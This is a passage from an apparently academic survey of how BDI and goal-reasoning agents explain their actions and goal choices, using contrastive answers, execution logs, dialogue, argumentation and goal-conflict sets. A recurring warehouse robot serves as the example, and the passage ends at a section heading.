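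People often ask for an explanation without naming a foil, as in "Why did you get your own card?" Winikoff's method then identifies every valid foil, works out the answer for each, and combines the answers, leaving out a factor only if it is irrelevant to all the foils. A valid foil is an action the agent did not take that could have come first on another branch of the same choice. For the coffee agent, the valid foils are borrowing a card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop alone includes all six factors, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. This policy is cautious because it never drops something the person may have wanted to know, but it does little to shorten the answer when one of the foils is far away in the tree.

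To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five branches per goal, figures based on a published tree for making pancakes. For every action in every tree, a program compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive one for each valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant, so the difference grew as the full explanation got longer. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system.

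This is good evidence that contrastive answers remain manageable in large trees when the person names a foil, but the test did not cover questions without one. The contrastive answers are also shorter partly because of an assumption about the listener. The full explanation includes the preconditions of all the earlier actions, while the contrastive one includes only those of the action in question. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about an action is implying that it was the first thing to surprise them. That seems fair for a worker who has been watching the robot, but less so for a supervisor who has just walked in.

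A short explanation is also of little use if it answers the wrong question. In one of Winikoff's sample scenarios, which is very close to the warehouse case, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a responder, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation, with charging as the foil, is that the drone moved instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. Most people would want to know why it wasn't guiding the responder. The answer is the low battery, which the filter has removed. In Winikoff's experiment with people, preferences between full and contrastive explanations varied by scenario, and a poorly matched foil is one likely reason. The simplest remedy is to let the person state the foil.

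### Explaining from the log

A goal tree describes what an agent might do on any occasion, so it doesn't distinguish between repetitions of the same action. The warehouse robot may visit the charger three times in a shift, once because there was no spare at the bench and twice because a supervisor sent it. All three visits correspond to the same node, so "why did you go to the charger?" has no single answer until someone says which visit they mean.

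Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, address this by attaching a time to each factor and taking the factors from plans that the agent executed. They say the 2021 model was limited by being atemporal when agents repeated a plan or when a plan called itself. They also define two new message types, one for asking why and one for answering, so that one agent can request an explanation from another. Their prototype implements the method for Jason, a widely used BDI programming language.

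Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, also work from the log, but they look for the moment at which the foil became impossible. Given an action and a foil, their method has four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the action.
2. It finds the plans that contain the foil, and picks the one whose conditions overlap most with those of the actual plan.
3. It lists the conditions that the foil plan needed and the actual plan did not.
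4. For each of these, it searches backwards through the log for the last event that made the condition false.

In the main example, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would explain that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan finds the same condition, but returns the event in which the robot dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge when it got there. The owner may not need this detail, but it would matter a lot to someone investigating why the robot wrongly believed there was no beer.

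However, the last event before a decision can be uninformative. In another of their examples, a self-driving car turns left instead of taking its usual right. The event that ruled out turning right was the removal of the car's belief that its route went right, which explains little. The traffic report that led to the change of route is the useful explanation, but Ex-Plan can trace the event back to the report only if the log records the connection.

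Davies and Esfandiari list further limits. The person has to supply the foil, and the method explains only why the foil was unavailable. If both plans were possible, it can't explain why the agent chose one of them unless the platform has logged the reason. The goal-tree algorithm always gives an explanation in that case, because it reports a valuing, but the valuing may be wrong, and a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none.

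### Letting the listener ask again

Each of these methods must set the amount of detail in advance. An alternative is to give a short answer and let the person ask for more.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype that explains an agent's actions from a log of its main events, such as selecting a plan or adding a goal. The prototype has a rule for tracing each type of event back to the one that caused it. An action happened because the agent selected a plan containing it, and the agent selected that plan because a condition held and an event triggered it. The chain could run back to the start of the program, so by default the explanation stops at the reasons for selecting a plan or forming an intention. The person can click on part of the answer to continue. If a robot has lifted some rubble, for instance, the person can ask why it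 believed it was at that location.

Koeman and colleagues also number each intention, which lets the explainer follow one task through a log where several overlap. The warehouse robot would need this because its delivery is suspended while it charges, and the log may mix events from the two tasks. They tried the system on a program for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs, and the program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators. The researchers had not yet tested it with operators, and it answered only "why" questions, not "why not" questions.

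Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, use a dialogue as the explanation. They assume that a person who asks "why?" has their own idea of what the agent should have done, and that it differs somewhere from the agent's account. To find that difference, either side can ask why an action did or didn't happen, name the plan behind it, ask why the agent selected that plan, and accept or dispute the beliefs it relied on.

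In one example, a planetary rover stops at a waypoint, and its human partner asks why it did not move on. They agree that the rover was at the waypoint and still had the goal of reaching its destination. The human then says that the terrain was safe, but the rover reports that it had perceived the terrain as unsafe two steps before the move was due. The conversation ends there because an observation comes from outside the agent, so there is no further reason to give for it. In a second example, the human expected a robot to inspect a wall before some barrels. The two turn out to disagree about priorities, because the human ranked the wall first and the robot ranked the two tasks equally.

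Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end. The participants must eventually either settle a point or move to an earlier moment, and they can't go back past the start of the log. Dennis and Oren also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will reach the source of the disagreement, which is either a plan that one side doesn't know, a difference in priorities, or an observation that only one side made.

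The proofs assume that both participants apply the program's rules correctly, which people often fail to do. Both participants in the sample dialogues were software, and Dennis and Oren chose the examples from a large number of generated dialogues because they made intuitive sense. Many of the others were unfocused, so Dennis and Oren propose a strategy in which each side asks only about points it disagrees with. Following a dialogue still takes more effort than listening to a single answer. That may be acceptable in an investigation after the event, but the worker at station 4 is unlikely to have time to go through the robot's beliefs one by one.

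### Whose vocabulary?

Even a correct and well-chosen explanation can use terms that don't suit its reader. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, distinguish three levels of explanation. The implementation level is for developers and uses the terms of the programming language. The design level is for software designers and refers to beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level is for end users and domain experts, and relates what happened to what the system is supposed to do for them.

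At each level, software turns the log into a narrative, a sequence of events described in plain sentences. The reader asks about an event, and the explanation consists of the other events in the narrative that caused it. The definition of a cause can vary with the level. In the version that Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) summarise under the same title, the implementation level links an event to the nearest goal within the same intention. The design level traces causes one step at a time, from an action to the intention behind it and from that intention to a new goal.

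For the warehouse robot, the three levels might produce "plan p7 selected for event +!restore(battery)", "I formed the intention to go to the charger because I had a new goal of restoring my battery", and "Your brackets will be late because I need to charge first". The worker needs the third, but Yan and colleagues' prototype covers only the first two. The third, the domain level, requires knowledge that the log does not contain, such as that a robot at the charger means a late delivery at station 4. They propose taking this knowledge from the descriptions of user needs that software teams write before programming.

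This also makes the psychological argument for BDI explanations look incomplete. Beliefs and goals are familiar concepts, but Yan and colleagues place them at the level of the software designer. A goal called "restore the battery" is a start and will be enough for some listeners, but connecting it to the listener's own work is a separate task.

### What the designer has to write

All of these methods depend on information that someone put into the program, much of which the agent doesn't need in order to act. An agent can run a plan without a statement of what each action achieves, but the algorithm needs that statement to link an action to a later one. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues point out that preconditions and postconditions are not part of their agents' core language. Their explainer ignores any internal action that has neither.

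Harbers and colleagues advise that every goal and belief in the tree should be meaningful, because the agent will repeat them to people. Koeman and colleagues instead ask the designer for a dictionary that translates the program's terms into phrases, so that "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes something like "enact route2 with target t2". For an operator who doesn't know what route2 is, the dictionary would also need to translate that name.

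Valuings require the most judgement. In *No Pizza for You*, a care robot chooses a meal for an elderly person, and the designer annotates each plan with its effect on values such as health and sustainability. Pizza from a large chain, for instance, adds 20 points to satisfying the person's desires. The same values apply to other decisions, so a concern for health can explain both the choice of meal and the decision to walk to the shop. But somebody had to choose the score of 20, and if it is wrong, the robot will choose badly and explain its choice faithfully, which at least gives the person a chance to object.

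The shape of the tree affects the explanation even when it doesn't affect behaviour. Harbers and colleagues give the example of an officer who goes to the head officer and reports new information. A designer could make these two neighbouring steps, so that the officer goes there in order to be able to report, or put "go to the head officer" underneath "report new information", so that going there is part of reporting. The officer would do the same things in the same order, but would explain them differently. A faithful explanation therefore reflects the program that ran, including what may be a fairly arbitrary decision about how to arrange the tree.

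They also propose adding background beliefs to the tree as conditions that are always true. These never change what the agent does, but they let the explanation mention the beliefs. For the warehouse robot, such a condition might be "a robot that runs flat blocks the aisle". This could be the most helpful thing the worker hears, and it may well be why the designers made the robot recharge. But the robot would have gone to the charger without this condition, so citing it isn't strictly faithful to what produced the behaviour. That hardly matters in a training simulation, where the aim is to teach someone the job. It could, however, mislead a worker who is trying to predict what the robot will do when the aisle is already blocked, because she might reasonably expect the belief to affect what the robot does.

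## Explaining why one goal was chosen over another

A goal tree can show that the warehouse robot drove to the stores to deliver brackets. It usually can't show why the robot chose to deliver brackets rather than count stock or clear pallets, because each of those tasks has its own tree. To explain that choice, the robot has to report how it selected its goal.

### How an agent selects its goals

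An agent with more goals than it can achieve has to work out which goals it can achieve together and which combination to prefer. The agent that Kondrakunta and colleagues describe estimates which goals are compatible by solving a knapsack problem, in which each goal uses some of a limited resource and the agent looks for the largest set of goals that the resource will cover. This is quicker than planning for every goal in detail. The agent then uses its ranking of goal types, which puts crises first, to choose between goals of different types.

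Floyd, Roberts and Aha, in *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*, rank goals by what a human supervisor cares about. Each type of goal has an expected effect on several factors, such as time or safety, which the designer codes as +1, 0 or −1. The supervisor gives each factor a weight between 0 and 1. The utility of a goal is then

```
utility = C1 × f1 × p1 + ... + Cn × fn × pn
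```

where *f* is the effect on a factor, *p* is the supervisor's weight for it, and *C* is a constant. The agent ignores any optional goal with a utility of zero or less and passes the rest to a planner. The planner has to achieve every compulsory goal, and adds optional ones when their utility outweighs the cost of the actions they need. Floyd and colleagues combine selection with planning because an agent that picks its favourite goals first may discover only later that it can't achieve them all. In simulated missions, their agent outperformed several simpler designs.

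Suppose the warehouse robot has 60 watt-hours of charge left, can't recharge before the end of the shift, and has three errands that its supervisor has marked as optional. Every errand takes time, and the supervisor gives saving time a weight of 0.2. With each constant set to 1, the utilities are:

| Errand | Energy needed | What it helps (supervisor's weight) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver brackets | 25 Wh | Keeping the line running (0.9) | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
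| Count stock | 28 Wh | Accurate stock records (0.6) | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Clear pallets | 30 Wh | Clear aisles (0.4) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

All three errands would take 83 Wh, which is too much, but any two will fit. The pairs differ in total utility, which is 1.1 for brackets and stock, 0.9 for brackets and pallets, and 0.6 for stock and pallets. Energy limits which errands fit but isn't subtracted from their utility. A knapsack check that only counts goals would rate the pairs equally, as would a ranking by type, since all three errands are ordinary tasks. The robot picks the pair with the highest utility, so it delivers the brackets and counts the stock, and someone asks why it isn't clearing the pallets.

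### Letting the options attack one another

Formal argumentation represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and determines which can be accepted. The usual definitions date back to Phan Minh Dung's work in 1995. A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. An admissible set that isn't contained in a larger one is a *preferred extension*. There may be several preferred extensions, and an argument is *sceptically justified* if it belongs to all of them and *credulously justified* if it belongs to at least one.

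*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) proposes using argumentation to choose between plans according to the values they promote or demote. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses argumentation for explanation as well. Each argument for an action is based on the action's value in the current situation, and the agent explains its choice by citing the arguments and their premises. It uses one form of explanation for actions whose arguments survived and another for actions whose arguments lost, so it can also explain why it didn't do something. Mariela Morveli-Espinoza and her colleagues have applied argumentation to goal selection by treating incompatible goals as attacking one another.

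The three errands are awkward for this approach, because no two of them are incompatible. If each goal could attack only a goal that it conflicts with, there would be no attacks, and the robot would accept all three. One solution is to argue about combinations instead:

1. Create an argument for each pair of errands that fits the battery.
2. Let each argument attack the other two, since the robot can carry out only one pair.
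3. Cancel any attack on a pair that is worth more than the attacker.
4. Keep the arguments that survive.

The pair worth 1.1 defeats the other two, and neither can defeat it. The robot could say, "I am delivering the brackets and counting the stock because that is worth more than either plan that includes the pallets." Without step 3, each pair would defend itself against the other two. There would be three preferred extensions, and the robot could say only that its choice was one of three defensible ones. The argumentation shows how the preferences determined the choice, but the preferences must be supplied separately.

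### Finding where two goals parted

Someone who wanted the pallets cleared may not care about every combination the robot considered. Jasinski's master's thesis, *Geração de Explicações Contrastivas para Seleção de Objetivos em Agentes BDI* (2022), compares how far two goals got in the agent's deliberation to answer the narrower question of why it chose one over the other. It does for goals what Winikoff's contrastive filter does for actions.

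In this kind of agent, a goal passes through a series of states. It is *active* once the agent's beliefs have triggered it, *pursuable* once the agent has found nothing that makes it impossible, and *executive* once the agent has committed to carrying it out. Jasinski's case study is a simulated cleaner, and its questions include three basic kinds of contrast:

- **Between states:** Why is mopping this square only active, instead of executive?
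- **Between goals:** Why is sweeping one square executive, while mopping another is only active?
- **Between times:** Why was replacing the mop not executive at step 2, when it was at step 6?

To explain why an agent chose one goal over another, the method uses a history of which beliefs and goals changed in each cycle and the rules that caused the changes. One procedure collects the conditions relevant to the contrast, which may be beliefs or a preference. A second reduces these to minimal sets, each sufficient to answer the question. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as necessary and no more.

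A person might ask the warehouse robot, "Why are you counting stock instead of clearing pallets?" Both errands have positive utility, and the robot could do either one along with the brackets, so only its ranking of the two explains the choice. It would answer, "I chose the stock count because you give accurate stock records more weight than clear aisles." This answer leaves out the battery because it would have covered either errand. If the person had asked, "Why aren't you clearing the pallets *as well*?", the robot would only have needed to explain that the battery couldn't cover both. An agent that confuses "instead" with "as well" could easily give a true but unhelpful explanation.

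Jasinski leaves open which of the possible explanations to give and how to word it. The thesis demonstrates the method on the cleaner but does not test whether people find the explanations useful.

### The smallest sets of goals that conflict

Research on oversubscription planning, where an agent has more goals than its resources allow it to achieve, addresses the question of why an agent did not pursue another goal as well. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) answers it with *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, or conflict sets. A set of goals is a conflict set if no plan can achieve all of them, but removing any one makes the rest achievable together.

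Their simplest algorithm for finding these sets works downwards from the full list:

1. Ask a planner whether it can achieve all the goals.
2. If it can't, remove one goal at a time and test each of the smaller sets.
3. Do the same for every set that still fails, and go no further with sets that succeed.
4. Report each failed set whose smaller sets all succeeded.

In the robot example, the three goals together need 83 Wh and fail the test, while the three pairs need 53, 55 and 58 Wh and pass. Four tests are therefore enough to show that the only conflict set is {brackets, stock, pallets}. A second algorithm starts with no goals and adds them one at a time. It would test all eight combinations here, but it works better when only a few goals can be achieved together.

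The answer to "Why does the plan not achieve Q?" then follows from a short rule:

```
Answer(Q) = the minimal sets of the form C without Q,
            where C is a conflict set containing only goals in Q
            and goals that the plan already achieves
```

With the pallets as Q, the rule returns {brackets, stock}, which means "If I cleared the pallets, I would have to give up either the brackets or the stock count." Another method is to generate one plan that clears the pallets and describe how it differs from the current plan. Eifler and colleagues point out that some of those differences may have nothing to do with the pallets, whereas a conflict set holds for every possible plan.

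They also notice that some conflicts are symmetrical. In a card game where the player could finish any two suits but not three, their method listed four separate conflict sets. They suggest that "It is only possible to finish two card suits" would be a better explanation, but their software did not produce such summaries. The robot's best answer is probably similar, such as "I can do any two of these three errands on the charge I have left."

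This answer still doesn't explain why the robot left the pallets behind. The conflict set treats the three errands identically, so the robot could have given a matching answer about the brackets if it had left those instead. Sometimes the conflicts come closer to explaining the choice. In one of Eifler and colleagues' examples, a planetary rover can't take a high-resolution image if it also collects either a soil sample or a rock sample. If all three are about equally valuable, that is a good reason to skip the image. But Eifler and colleagues generally leave the choice to the user, because they assume that people's preferences are hard to specify in advance. Their explanations are meant to help the user choose goals, look at the resulting plan, and choose again.

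### Do conflict explanations help people choose?

Researchers have tested these explanations more thoroughly than the other two kinds. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, began with a study of six planning researchers, who planned deliveries with limited fuel. The three who could ask about conflicts all scored 9 out of a possible 14, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up early and the other two averaged 8.5 after using all ten attempts. Six people are too few to establish much, but their complaints identified a limitation of the tool. It could only answer questions about an existing plan, and most participants started with a set of goals that no plan could achieve.

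A much larger study followed in 2022. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, recruited online participants for three planning problems, with 100 people on each. Half could ask questions and half could not. The group with explanations had the higher average score on all three problems, but the size of the advantage varied:

| Problem | Conflict sets | Advantage of the group with explanations |
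|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon of errands | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Package transport | 37 | Significant from about 15 minutes onwards |
| Mars rover | 102 | Not significant |

On the rover problem, people who had used the tool before seemed to benefit more from the explanations, but the difference between returning users who had explanations and those who didn't was not significant either. So the benefit was least clear on the problem with the most conflicts, where people presumably need the most help.

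The study may also overstate the benefit. Eifler and colleagues excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, which removed a quarter of its first-time users. The other group had no equivalent test of engagement, so it may have kept more people who weren't trying very hard.

Participants in both studies were told what each goal was worth. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that this contradicts their own assumption that people can't easily express their preferences as numbers, but it gave them a way to score the plans. The results therefore show that conflict explanations can help people find a good compromise when they already know what they want, but not that the explanations help people work out what they want. No participant was in the position of the person asking about the pallets, who hears an agent justify a choice it made by itself.

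### Asking in ordinary language

The early tools had a fixed menu of questions and answered with lists of conflicts. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) proposed using large language models to handle the conversation, and Eifler and Fouilhé (2025) demonstrated a planning platform with such an interface. One language model translates the person's question into a formal one, conventional planning software, not a language model, computes the answer, and another language model puts that answer into words.

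*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which also answers questions such as "How can I achieve this?" For these, it uses *minimal correction sets*, the smallest sets of goals that a person could drop to make the rest achievable. Each correction set contains at least one goal from every conflict set. The robot has three correction sets, {brackets}, {stock} and {pallets}, because dropping any one errand solves the problem. If asked how it could clear the pallets, the robot would leave out {pallets} and reply, "You would need to cancel either the brackets or the stock count."

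Fouilhé and colleagues compared this language-model interface with one that used fixed questions and template answers. Participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflict sets. The 66 people who used the language models scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, and the 65 who used templates scored 20.5. The difference was not significant, but the language-model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They also typed or clicked about half as many questions (11 against 23), partly because one question, such as "Can I add any other goal?", could trigger several queries. The system had suggested 62 percent of their questions.

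Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people who engage with the interface benefit more from it. The correlation could also arise because more capable or motivated people asked more questions.

A language model could misstate a correct answer when putting it into words. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system, which used GPT-4.1-mini, had interpreted 91 correctly. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed conflicts. If the model summarised {brackets, stock} as "you would have to give up the brackets and the stock count", the person would think that clearing the pallets meant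 giving up two goals, when giving up one would be enough.

### The cost of finding the conflicts

Three errands are easy to check by adding up their energy, but real errands share routes, so the robot may be able to clear the pallets on its way back from station 4 for much less than 30 Wh. Calculating the saving requires a planner, and the number of combinations it may have to test doubles with each extra goal.

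In their 2020 tests, Eifler and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per problem. When the budget was a quarter of what the best known plan for all the goals requires, their most successful method found every conflict set for 1,026 of 1,517 problems. With a budget of three quarters, the best result was 580 problems. A larger budget, such as a bigger battery, makes the explanation harder to compute because there are more possible plans to rule out.

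Answering a single question takes less computation than finding every conflict, because the software can treat the pallets as compulsory and look for conflicts only among the other goals. Better algorithms also help. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) reported methods that far outperformed the earlier ones, and extended the approach to goals about timing and order. But *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, 2024) still found that exact conflict sets could be computed only for fairly small problems. Its realistic example, unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, was too large.

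One solution is to consider only plans that stay close to what a trained policy would do, for instance by departing from it in at most three actions. This makes larger problems manageable, but the robot may report a conflict between goals that a more unusual plan would avoid. It never reports that goals are compatible when they aren't. To be accurate, the robot would have to say, "I can't also clear the pallets without departing further from my usual way of working." The person could then ask for a wider search, which would take longer.

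The user studies avoided the delay by computing all the conflicts beforehand, which required a fixed list of goals. A robot that receives a new errand mid-shift would have to update its conflict sets before it could explain which goals the errand displaced.

### Putting utilities into words

The argumentation and contrastive answers both rely on the robot's preferences, which may not accurately reflect what the supervisor wants. Floyd and colleagues list several reasons. A supervisor may mention only the preferences that seem relevant at the time, or state them loosely ("drive slowly" instead of "stay under 40 km/h"). Some supervisors won't have thought about a factor until it comes up, and others may deliberately withhold their preferences.

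Suppose the supervisor never mentioned clear aisles. Floyd and colleagues suggest, as one option, leaving such a factor out of the calculation. Clearing the pallets would then have a utility of −0.2 because of the time it takes, and the robot would discard that goal before considering the battery. "I can do only two of these three errands on the charge I have left" would still be true, but it would not be a faithful explanation, because the robot would have ignored the pallets even with a full charge. Conflict sets show which goals can be achieved together, not how the agent chose between them. The faithful explanation is "You haven't told me that clear aisles matter", and the supervisor can correct that in a few seconds.

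Coarse preferences can make an explanation unfaithful. In their experiments, Floyd and colleagues converted the supervisor's weights to low, medium or high, counting anything from 0.25 to 0.75 as medium. Accurate stock records (0.6) and clear aisles (0.4) would both be medium, so the two errands would tie. If the robot broke the tie by the order of its list, "You care more about accurate stock records" would be true of the supervisor but would not be the reason for the robot's choice.

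## Explaining a new, changed or refused goal

A supervisor who gives a robot a list of errands knows what is on the list. But an agent that can create and revise its own goals may do something nobody asked for, do a weaker version of what someone requested, or refuse and do nothing. To explain any of these outcomes, it needs a record of where its goals came from as well as how it ranked them.

### How a surprise becomes a goal

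Goal-driven autonomy can supply a record of this kind, because the agent forms each new goal in response to something it did not expect. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced an early example, ARTUE, an agent for games and simulations with hostile opponents and incomplete information. The table shows what the warehouse robot might log at each step of the cycle when its wheel drags.

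| Step | What the agent does | The robot's log at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Predicts what it should observe if the plan is working | Charge should be 40 percent |
| Discrepancy detection | Compares the prediction with what it observes | Charge is 18 percent |
| Internal explanation | Proposes a cause for the difference | A dragging wheel is draining the battery |
| Goal formulation | Creates a goal that responds to the cause | Have the wheel inspected |
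| Goal management | Adds, removes or reorders goals | Inspection first, delivery suspended |

If the worker at station 4 asks why the robot is heading for the repair bay, the robot can answer by reading the log from the bottom up. It put the inspection ahead of her delivery. It set the inspection as a goal because it inferred that a wheel was dragging. It inferred this because it had 18 percent charge instead of the 40 percent it expected from its plan, which assumed normal consumption on that route.

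*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd et al., 2018) describes the same kind of backtracking. In its example, when a person asks why an agent formulated a new goal, the agent goes back to the obstacle it had inferred, then to the failure of the seventh action in its plan, and finally to its choice of that plan because it was more efficient than the others.

The robot's internal explanation is now the middle part of the explanation it gives to someone else. How far back the robot should go depends on who is asking. The worker mostly needs to know that her delivery is suspended, while a mechanic needs the charge readings and the guess about the wheel. If the mechanic asks, "Why the wheel and not the battery?", the robot can answer only if it also logged the causes it considered and rejected.

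People may also ask why a discrepancy mattered, since some discrepancies don't affect the agent's goals. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest using a dependency graph to answer, which links each action to the parts of the goal that rely on it. The robot could then add that 18 percent wasn't enough to reach station 4.

### When the agent's motives shift

Some agents of this kind choose among their goals by weighing several standing motives. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Aha, in *Towards Explainable NPCs* (2018), include this in their design for an assistant character in a video game. Each motive has an urgency between 0 and 1, which changes over time, and each goal has a fitness, which is how well it would serve that motive. The agent picks the goal with the highest total:

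```
score(goal) = sum over all motives of (urgency of motive × fitness of goal for it)
```

The motives include a social one (doing what people have asked), opportunity (conserving resources and keeping options open) and exploration. With invented numbers, the warehouse robot might choose between delivering and recharging like this:

| Motive | Urgency at 9:00 | Urgency at 10:40 | Fitness of delivering | Fitness of recharging |
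|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Opportunity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Exploration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At 9:00 delivering the brackets scores 0.57 and recharging scores 0.35, so the robot sets off with them. By 10:40 delivering scores 0.69 and recharging 0.95, so it turns back. The robot can faithfully explain the switch by saying "Conserving charge has become more urgent since nine." It would be wrong to say "Your delivery matters less to me now", because the delivery's score has gone up. To tell which explanation is faithful, the robot has to keep its old urgencies as well as the current ones.

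The game character would tell the player its current goal and plan at every step, or report "exploration" when it was only trying things out. Molineaux and colleagues proposed to measure how well players understood the character partly by the share of their requests it could achieve, reasoning that people who understand an agent will stop asking it for things it can't do. They had not yet run the evaluation.

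### Following one goal through its life

A person who set a goal often just wants to know what happened to it. The goal lifecycle, a model by Roberts and colleagues, suits this question because it tracks each goal separately. The agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into one or more possible plans, commits to one of them and dispatches that plan for execution. If it detects a problem while monitoring the plan, it evaluates the goal again. It may then carry on, drop the goal, or try to resolve the problem by repairing the plan, making new plans or deferring the goal.

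Suppose the warehouse robot has to reach station 4 by 11:00, when the line will run out of brackets. Its plan predicts arrival at 10:30 and allows for arrival as late as 10:40. Then a fallen pallet pushes the estimate back to 10:50. That is later than the plan allows, but the robot can still meet the deadline, so it keeps the goal and looks for another route. If the estimate had moved to 11:10, the robot might have dropped the delivery. A worker who sees the robot turn round can't tell whether it is changing its route or dropping the delivery unless it explains, for example by saying "I am still bringing your brackets, by another route."

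Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open whether the lifecycle stores enough information to answer every question a user might ask, and how an explanation should use the lifecycle's performance measures. The 10:40 limit, for example, means nothing to the worker, who only wants to know whether the brackets will arrive before the line stops.

*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) gives exact definitions of dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming a goal. It was the first paper to specify suspending and aborting for all the common types of goal, including goals to keep something true. These distinctions affect what a listener should expect. If the robot tells the worker it has suspended her delivery, she can wait for it to resume, but if it has dropped the delivery, she should fetch the brackets herself.

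### Settling for a weaker goal

Michael Cox and his colleagues treat each goal operation as transforming one goal into another. In their main example, an agent that stacks blocks into towers starts with the goal that each block be *stably on* the one below, which takes one piece of mortar per joint. The tower has three joints, but the agent has only one piece of mortar, so it relaxes *stably on* to *on* and stacks the blocks loose. A loose tower scores fewer points than a solid one but more than no tower.

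One version of the agent makes this change in a separate part of the program that monitors its reasoning, and the log would contain roughly these events:

1. The agent selected the goal of a stable tower.
2. The planner received that goal, along with the fact that there was one piece of mortar, and returned no plan.
3. The monitor noticed the missing plan and set out to give the planner an achievable goal.
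4. It looked up "stably on" in a hierarchy of relations, found the more general relation "on" directly above it, and substituted that.

Reading the log backwards shows that the agent gave up on the stable tower because it needed three pieces of mortar and had one. The log doesn't show why a loose tower was an acceptable substitute. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that this explanation may have to come from the hierarchy, in which the two relations are closely related. That accurately describes how the agent chose, but it may not satisfy a person who wanted the tower to bear weight. That person might also ask why the agent couldn't use its one piece of mortar on the bottom joint.

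The same problem arises when station 4 is closed and the warehouse robot leaves the brackets on the rack beside it. "Station 4 is closed" explains why the robot didn't leave them at the station, but not why it chose the rack. The robot should explain that choice too, because the worker may well object to it if the rack is too high for her to reach.

A designer can also build the relaxation into the planner, as a rule for what to do when mortar runs out. This avoids a failed planning attempt, but the goal then changes during the search for a plan, and the agent may have no separate event to report. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that when the goal changes in the monitor, the trace must also include the monitor's reasoning.

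### The delivery drone

Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate the need for these explanations with a drone whose remote operator tells it to deliver a package and return to its starting point. A large body of water lies between the package and the drop-off point. If the drone flies straight there and back, as the operator expects, there is little to explain. The table summarizes three changes the paper makes to this scenario. The misreading in the last row is an inference.

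| What happens | What the drone does with its goals | What the operator may wrongly conclude | Answer that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone flies round the water because it considers crossing it dangerous, which the operator doesn't know | Nothing: it keeps the goal and plans with a hidden preference | It was pursuing some other goal | It had only the operator's goal, but avoids flying over water |
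| The operator knows about the preference, but a fire blocks the way out, and low fuel then forces the drone to cross the water on the way home | Nothing: it keeps the goal and replans twice | It collected a second package near the fire and delivered it by the water | A fire blocked its path, and getting home mattered more than avoiding water |
| The drone sees a car crash and airlifts the driver to hospital | Formulates a new goal, selects it over the delivery, and later gives up the delivery | It malfunctioned, or delivered to the wrong place | It took up a goal to help a victim, and then lacked the fuel to deliver |

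In two of the three stories, the drone never changes its goal, although the operator has good reason to think it did. Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that an operator who knows an agent can change its goals will be more likely to suspect a change whenever it acts oddly. An agent that reasons about its goals must therefore also be able to explain that it has not changed them.

Some of the water-avoiding drone's sample answers could be better. When the operator asks whether its plan was the most efficient one, the drone says yes, given its preferences. The operator doesn't know those preferences, so the answer is true but likely to mislead, and the drone mentions the water only after another question. A better reply would be, "No, flying over the water would have been shorter, but I consider it too dangerous."

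The drone made two decisions after the crash, and each needs its own explanation. It interrupted the delivery because the driver's injuries looked serious and it is programmed to prevent loss of life. In Malle's terms, the injuries are a belief reason and the programming is part of the causal history behind it. The drone later abandoned the delivery because carrying the driver had used too much fuel. An operator who heard only about the rescue might wrongly expect the package to arrive late.

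The operator asks most of the sample questions after the flight, because Dannenhauer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the drone and operator can't communicate during it. They would also like agents to volunteer an explanation when they detect that their behaviour will look strange. Otherwise the operator may be left with tens or hundreds of questions at the end, and might decide that the drone is unreliable and stop using it.

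### What the drone would have to remember

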